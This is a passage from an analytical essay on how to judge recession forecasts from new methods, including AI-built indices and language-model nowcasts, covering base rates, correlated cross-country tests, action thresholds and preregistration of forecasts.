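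The signal was almost certainly a false alarm. GDP grew by more than 2% in every quarter from January to September, and unemployment fell. The NBER has not announced a peak, which is stronger evidence here than for the August 2025 forecast. If a recession had been under way in January, its peak would have come at least eleven months before December 2026, and the committee announced five of the six peaks it has identified since 1978 within nine months. A recession that began now would not make the signal right, because the index indicated that one was already under way in January.

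This failure should lower confidence in the index by an amount that depends on how many formulas Zandi and Claude Code tried. In the earlier comparison, good rules get 95% of business cycles right and poor ones get 56% right. A good rule therefore fails in a given cycle 5% of the time and a poor one 44%, so the false alarm multiplies the odds that the index is a good rule by $0.05/0.44 \approx 0.11$.

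| Good rules among those tried | Chance the rule is good, after a perfect fit | After one false alarm as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | Under 1% |

Zandi has not published how many formulas he tried, so it is unclear how much the false alarm counts against the index. If he tested only a few well-motivated formulas, the index could still be good and the false alarm bad luck. If he searched widely, one false alarm is enough to conclude that the index is probably a poor rule.

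His point about participation is still reasonable. In November 2026 the unemployment rate fell while the labour force shrank by 178,000 people and participation slipped to 61.8%. The index may be a useful measure of slack in the job market even if it does not reliably detect recessions.

### Language models in a live test

Around the end of March 2026, Opper asked six language models whether the United States was in a recession. All six said it was not, which now appears to have been correct, but anyone relying on the base rate would have given the same answer. Four of them predicted a recession within twelve months, a period that runs until the end of March 2027.

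A much larger live record exists for nowcasts. LiveMacroEval, a test by Zhao and colleagues, covered US figures published between December 2025 and May 2026 and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. As a check, the researchers let one model keep searching the web for five days after an official release, and its estimates quickly moved to the published figure. Even a short delay in cutting off the forecasts would therefore have let the models look up the answers instead of estimating them.

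The main comparison was with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to figures that usually move share prices. From past data, they estimated how far a surprise in each indicator moves the S&P 500 in the minutes around its release. They then used each model's nowcast to predict that movement. The score is

$$\text{LiveMacro Score} = \frac{SS_{\text{cons}} - SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{cons}} + SS_{\text{model}}},$$

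where each $SS$ is a sum of squared errors in predicting the market's movement. The economists' forecast implies no surprise and so no movement. A score of 0 matches the economists, and a positive score beats them.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the economists, and the other three models scored modestly below zero. The models tended to beat the economists on production and housing figures, roughly match them on employment, and do worse on inflation and consumer demand. A model that copied the economists' forecast would also score 0, but three tests found no sign of copying.

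Zhao and colleagues also simulated betting a dollar every hour on each model's latest nowcast. Three of the four models earned more on GDP than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, although the New York Fed's earned even more. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on a single quarter's GDP release, so they are much closer to one test than to 1,423 independent ones.

A follow-up in July and August 2026 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three set-ups. It scored −0.080 with a plain prompt, −0.055 with a financial-analysis tool, and +0.020 as a team of agents in which one did the research and another checked it.

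The team did better partly because it stayed closer to the economists. Suppose the official figure differs from their forecast by $a$, and the model's nowcast differs from it by $d$. The model's gain in squared error is

$$a^2 - (a-d)^2 = d(2a-d).$$

This is positive only when the model's forecast differs from the economists' in the right direction and by less than twice the surprise. In November 2026 the jobs figure was 96,000 below the economists' forecast. A model forecast 50,000 below theirs would have been more accurate than theirs, while one 200,000 below would have been less accurate. In units of each indicator's usual surprise, the plain prompt's forecasts differed from the economists' by 0.97 on average, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62. The plain prompt got the direction right 38% of the time. The team's forecasts differed by 0.26 on average and got the direction right 54%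 of the time.

Even the follow-up used a model from 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. Developers have since released more capable models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which Gunsilius and colleagues tested. ForecastBench, a contest that Zhao and colleagues cite as a live test of general forecasting, also uses questions whose answers are not yet known, but it does not focus on economic indicators.

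### Accuracy without a turning point

LiveMacroEval's first test covered a sharp slowdown but no known turning point. Suppose two nowcasters give the same estimates throughout every expansion, but when a recession begins, one recognises it within a month while the other keeps extrapolating growth for half a year. No number of expansion months could show which is which.

Matching the economists is also a low standard at turning points. An and colleagues found that economists have often still been forecasting growth late in a recession year. A model that matched them in calm periods might fail to predict the same recessions. It might also do better, since a model that searches the news every hour could detect a collapse sooner than a monthly survey. A period without a collapse can't test that possibility.

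A nowcasting model that had correctly predicted the loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026 would have been more accurate than every economist who expected a gain. But the November figure alone can't show whether the loss reflected a single weak month or the start of a recession.

Poor nowcasts would be more informative than good ones, because a model that can't estimate last month's employment is unlikely to detect a recession from employment data.

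### Who owns the record when the model changes

A live forecasting record applies to the whole system that produced it, including the prompt, tools and division of work as well as the underlying model. In LiveMacroEval's follow-up, the score ranged from −0.080 to +0.020 as those other parts changed and the model stayed the same. The labels "Claude Sonnet 4.5" and "Claude" are therefore too broad to identify the system behind any of these records.

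Replacing models is a particular problem for judging recession forecasts because evidence builds up so slowly. The skilled forecaster imagined earlier gained an average of 0.097 nats a year over someone who knew only the base rate. If a developer replaced an equally skilled language model every year, and each new version started without a record, a typical version would have a likelihood ratio of only $e^{0.097} \approx 1.1$ in its favour by the time it was replaced.

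Retraining a random forest can even hide a failed forecast. The outcome for August 2025 became known a year later, so Moody's can now add that month to the training data as one with no recession after it. About 63% of the new trees will then be trained on that month. If those trees split completely, the recalculated probability for August 2025 will be at most about 37%, instead of 49%. Zandi's comment that no reading so high had passed without a recession could then look true again. To prevent this, a forecaster has to keep every reading as first published, as the Philadelphia Fed does with the ADS index.

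A formula's track record applies only as long as nobody changes the formula. Zandi told Axios that he was still playing with Claude and would let people know if he came up with a better formula. A revised index would start with no failures in live use, and he could adjust it until it no longer gave the January 2026 signal when applied to past data.

One solution is to treat the track record as belonging to whoever publishes the forecasts. Moody's record would then include the 49% reading and the index's false alarm, whatever method the firm uses next. Similarly, a forecaster could commit to asking a developer's newest model the same question every month and publishing its answer. That record could span decades, but it would test how the forecaster chooses and uses models. It would be weaker evidence about the newest model, which might have produced only the last few forecasts.

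## What a new method can show before many recessions have passed

Even a skilled forecaster who publishes one yes-or-no recession forecast a year would need about 31 years to build a convincing record, and no version of a language model stays in use that long. Defenders of new methods can object that requiring such a record would rule out good methods along with bad ones. They can add that a warning from any method better than chance is some evidence of a recession, and that ignoring it makes estimates worse.

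### A likelihood ratio that nobody has measured

Bayes' rule supports part of this objection. A signal is better than chance if its likelihood ratio is above 1, and multiplying the odds of a recession by such a ratio raises them. Someone who puts the chance of a recession at 15% and leaves it there after a warning is also making a claim about the method, that its ratio is exactly 1, and the lack of a track record doesn't justify that claim.

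So the strict view, that a call from an untested method is no evidence at all, is wrong unless there is reason to think the method worthless. But the argument shows only that the estimate should rise, not by how much. Suppose that a new method is either good or worthless. A good one warns in 80% of the years in which a recession begins and in 10% of other years, for a likelihood ratio of 8. A worthless one warns in 20% of years whatever happens. If $g$ is the probability that the method is good, the ratio for its warning is

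$$\frac{0.80g + 0.20(1-g)}{0.10g + 0.20(1-g)}.$$

| Chance that the method is good | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Chance of recession, starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 15% |
| 10% | 1.37 | 19% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 37% |
| 90% | 6.7 | 54% |
| 100% | 8 | 59% |

Developers who announce a new method usually encourage readers to use the bottom row. Starting from a 10% chance that the method is good, the estimate rises to 19%, close to the moderate sceptic's estimate. Even 10% may be too high for a formula found through a wide search.

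Years without a recession raise $g$, but slowly. In such a year, a good method gives no warning with probability 90%, and a worthless one with probability 80%. Ten recession-free years without a warning multiply the odds that the method is good by $(0.9/0.8)^{10} \approx 3.2$, which raises $g$ from 10% to 27%. To raise it faster, the maker needs evidence beyond the next few US recessions.

### Many countries, few separate shocks

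One way to test a new method on more recessions is to use data from other countries. Loungani and Trehan describe a study that found 72 recessions in 63 countries by 1999, six times as many as the United States has had since 1948. But countries often fall into recession together, so these recessions don't provide 72 independent tests.

*From recession to recovery*, by IMF economists Terrones, Scott and Kannan, counts 122 completed recessions in 21 advanced economies from 1960 to early 2009. Thirty-seven of them belonged to three episodes, around 1975, 1980 and 1992, when at least ten of the countries were in recession at once. A fourth episode was under way when the paper was written. *Global Recessions*, by Kose, Sugawara and Terrones, finds four years in seven decades (1975, 1982, 1991 and 2009) in which world GDP per person fell and other measures of global activity weakened.

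Suppose that $n$ countries go through the same shock, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between a method's success in one country and its success in another. The results are then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

separate tests. If $\rho$ is 0.5, sixteen countries are worth 1.9 tests. A thousand countries would be worth just under two, because the total can never exceed $1/\rho$.

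This sharply reduces the evidence from the OECD's 20-country test of Doombot, which included the 2008 crisis. *The Sahm Rule and Predicting the Great Recession* (2023) found two successive quarters of falling GDP during that crisis in 32 of 39 countries. At the same rate, a 20-country test would contain about 16 recessions from a single shock. In *Doombot Recession Outlook*, Chalaux and Turner (2023) discuss one other past episode, the euro area crisis, which their algorithm predicted less well. With $\rho$ at 0.5, two shocks count as at most four separate tests, fewer than the six recessions the United States alone has had since the start of 1980.

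Comparing countries within the same quarter avoids part of the problem, because a worldwide shock affects both sides of the comparison. A method then scores well only if it gives higher probabilities to the countries that go into recession than to those that don't. In December 2023, Chalaux and Turner published forecasts that anyone can score this way. They put the probability of recession above 50% in two consecutive quarters of the coming year for Germany, France, Finland, Portugal and Sweden, and above 25% for the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland and Belgium. They described the risk for the United States in 2024 as small. Their text gives ranges, so calculating a Brier score would require the exact probabilities. The forecasts are also not fully independent. Falling house prices were the main reason for most of the high probabilities, so if house prices mattered less than the models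 assumed, several forecasts would be wrong together.

A model can do well on a pooled test and still be poor at telling countries apart. The OECD found that a random forest trained on all 20 countries at once gave highly correlated predictions across countries, with probabilities that rarely exceeded 50%. It was among the best methods when a probability of 15% counted as a warning and the worst when the cutoff was 50%.

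Pooling also mixes definitions of recession. Terrones and colleagues identified peaks and troughs from GDP alone and required a recession to last at least two quarters. They described the NBER's method as subjective and impossible to replicate internationally. The choice of definition can change whether a warning counts as early or late. *Doombot versus other machine‑learning methods for evaluating recession risks in OECD countries* dates the US recession from the third quarter of 2008, while the NBER counts January 2008 as the first month. A model that first gave a warning in May 2008 would have been early by the OECD's date but four months late by the NBER's.

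Finally, a method may need different settings in different countries. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) reports that the Sahm rule, tested in 32 countries, worked better with a separate threshold for each country than with the half-point threshold used in the United States. A success in Portugal with a Portuguese threshold is some evidence that rising unemployment is a useful signal, but much weaker evidence that half a point is the right threshold for the next US recession.

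### Outcomes that arrive sooner

The maker of a method can also publish forecasts of more frequent events related to recessions, such as a quarterly fall in GDP or a half-point rise in unemployment. US GDP fell in 14% of quarters between 1968 and 2004, close to the 15% of years in which a recession begins. If each quarterly forecast provided as much evidence as each of the earlier forecaster's annual ones, a forecaster would need about eight years instead of 31 to show an advantage over a rival who always states the base rate. Falls in GDP tend to come in runs, so a rival who raised the probability after every bad quarter would be harder to beat.

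How far such a record supports a recession call depends on how closely the two skills go together. Suppose that 90% of methods that are good at calling recessions are also good at forecasting quarterly contractions, but so are 50% of methods that are poor at calling recessions. If a method's record gives evidence of 20 to 1 that it is good at contractions, the likelihood ratio for its skill at recessions is only

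$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 0.1}{20 \times 0.5 + 0.5} \approx 1.7.$$

Even an unlimited record of success on contractions could not raise this ratio above $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. Failure would be more informative, since evidence of 20 to 1 that the method is bad at contractions would count 3.6 to 1 against its skill at recessions.

The best substitute outcome is therefore one that is hard to forecast without skill at forecasting recessions. A large rise in unemployment seems better than next month's job growth, which a method can often estimate by assuming that recent trends continue. But unemployment is an imperfect substitute. In the OECD study, the country thresholds identified about two-thirds of recessions at an early stage, and about a third of the signals came outside recessions. A method that correctly forecast every threshold crossing would make the same errors if it treated each one as a recession.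 The timing can also be wrong. *The Sahm Rule and Predicting the Great Recession Across OECD Countries* found that in almost every country except the United States, the unemployment rule put the start of the 2008 recession later than GDP did.

A language model's record on forecasting questions of every kind is the broadest substitute for a track record on recessions. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases, including FRED, a large collection of economic series, according to Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

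Early rankings in such contests can be unreliable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), from a company that sells human forecasts, reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By April, after more questions had been settled, only one did. A strong result over many settled questions is a good but limited reason to raise $g$ for a recession forecast from the same system, since a model could rank highly on a wide mix of questions without being able to recognise a turning point.

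### Reasons to expect a method to work

An economic explanation can raise $g$ before any outcome is known, and Doombot's economic restrictions did tend to improve its forecasts.

Evidence from the stock market is less encouraging. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared 200 published predictors of share returns with predictors from a mechanical search through 29,000 accounting ratios. The published predictors kept 53% of their returns on average after the periods in which researchers first tested them, and the mechanical ones kept 51% after the same periods. Published predictors that came with a formal economic model did no better than their mechanical counterparts and may have done worse.

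This result applies only partly to recessions. Share returns provide data on thousands of companies every month, so a mechanical search has a good chance of separating real patterns from accidents. A search over twelve recessions has much less data, so an economic reason for preferring one formula to another should matter more. Still, Chen and colleagues show that experts' approval of an explanation is weak evidence that a pattern will last.

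Explanations have also become very easy to produce. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) had language models write several complete papers about each of the stock-market signals they had mined, with a different theoretical justification in each paper. Some of the papers cited literature that did not exist, according to an earlier version, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025). If an assistant can supply a plausible story for any formula, good or bad, then having a story has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence that the formula is good.

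An explanation written afterwards can still gain support if it implies something else that people can check now. Zandi's index is based on the assumption that falling participation reflects people giving up looking for work. If so, the number of people outside the labour force who want a job should rise along with the index. The US household survey measures this number every month, so economists could test that part of the explanation without waiting for a recession.

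### When to act on a weak warning

A warning can be too weak to make a recession likely and still be strong enough to justify precautions. Suppose that acting costs $C$ and that, if a recession comes, having acted avoids a loss of $L$. With a recession probability of $p$, acting pays on average when $pL > C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose that preparing emergency support would cost a government \$10 billion and would avoid \$60 billion of losses if a recession came. The government should prepare if the probability of a recession is above $10/60$, or about 17%. The base rate of 15% is too low to justify preparing, but a warning from a new method with a 10% chance of being good raises the probability to about 19%, which is high enough.

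Acting on that warning gains about \$1.7 billion on average, because the small chance that the method is good outweighs the likelier small loss. If the method is worthless, the chance of recession is still 15%, and acting loses \$1 billion on average. If the method is good, the chance of recession is 59%, and acting gains about \$25 billion.

A weak warning changes the right decision only when the threshold for preparing lies between the estimated chance of recession before the warning and the estimate after it. If the threshold were 10%, the government should prepare every year, with or without the warning, and if it were 50%, a rise from 15% to 19% should make no difference.

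The threshold should be based on costs, not on what would have worked best in the past. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) compared the two approaches using simulations and two existing models of financial and currency crises. Thresholds tuned to past data shifted as new observations arrived, and they fitted the past better but on average predicted new data less well. In the paper's example, a fixed threshold of 20% suits a policymaker who considers a missed crisis four times as bad as a false alarm. This matches $C/L$ when $L$ is five times $C$, because someone who misses a recession loses $L$ but has saved $C$, a net loss of four times $C$.

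A user's threshold for acting can also help in choosing between models. In the San Francisco Fed study, at the 25% cutoff, the chance of a recession within six months was 26% after a soft-data warning and 50% after a hard-data warning. A user with a threshold of 20% has reason to act on either warning, and Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues found that the soft data would catch more downturns. A user with a threshold of 40% has reason to act only on the hard-data warnings.

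This reasoning requires a realistic probability. If the new method gives an 80% chance of recession, but doubts about the method reduce that to 19%, the government should compare its threshold with the 19%. A government that spends the \$10 billion may still think a recession unlikely, so the method's maker can't cite the spending as evidence that the method works.

### What to publish before the outcome is known

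Suppose a firm announces in December 2026, "Our AI system has identified every recession since 1960 and now signals a high risk of recession in the year ahead." Nobody could score that claim fairly, but the firm could make it testable by publishing eight details.

| Detail | In the announcement | What the firm could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Recession" | The start of a US recession, as dated by the NBER |
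| Period | "The year ahead" | First month of recession between January and December 2027; final grade on 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | "High risk" | 35% |
| Model version | "Our AI system" | Archived code, the exact language model, prompt and settings, and a rule for replacing the model |
| Data vintages | Nothing | A copy of every series as downloaded on 4 December 2026 |
| Variants tried | Nothing | 2,400 formulas, with a log of their results |
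| Benchmark | Nothing | A constant 15%, and a named yield-spread model's figure from the same day |
| Scoring rule | "Identified every recession" | Brier score and log score |

The final grade comes a year after the forecast period to allow for the NBER's delay in announcing recessions.

The firm's perfect record is weaker evidence of skill because the firm tried 2,400 variants. If each worthless formula has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a lucky match, as in the earlier example, 2,400 of them should produce two or three matches. Readers can take that into account without waiting for 2027.

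If the firm saves its data, others can rerun the forecast with the figures it had at the time. The OECD found that after GDP revisions, seven more countries appeared to have been shrinking in early 2008. Using the revised figures in forecasts for June 2008 raised those countries' recession probabilities by 15 to 30 percentage points. If the firm kept only its code, it could rerun the model on revised data in 2028 and report a better forecast than the one it made.

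The model version is the hardest detail to keep fixed, because developers retire language models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using this turnover as a test. Researchers settle their prompts and settings on current models, publish them with precise criteria for eligible future models, and then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They cannot tune their prompts to that model, because it does not exist yet when they publish them.

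Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks where the effect a researcher might want to find was absent. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered trial, six of seven such combinations did not produce the false effect on the new model. Their template also covers unusable answers and what happens when a model is retired. The imaginary firm could adopt these rules and start a separate record for each new model.

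Once the firm has published its probability and the benchmark, the result is easy to interpret. If a recession begins in 2027, the likelihood ratio in favour of the firm's 35% over the constant 15% is $0.35/0.15 \approx 2.3$. If none begins, it is $0.65/0.85 \approx 0.76$. Neither outcome would be enough to show whether the system has skill, so the firm should also publish forecasts for quarterly GDP and unemployment, and for other countries, under the same rules.

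The firm could still cheat by privately registering ten forecasts, ranging from 5% to 95%, and revealing only the one that proved most accurate. To rule that out, it would have to post every forecast in one public archive on dates set in advance, even when the forecast is unremarkable.
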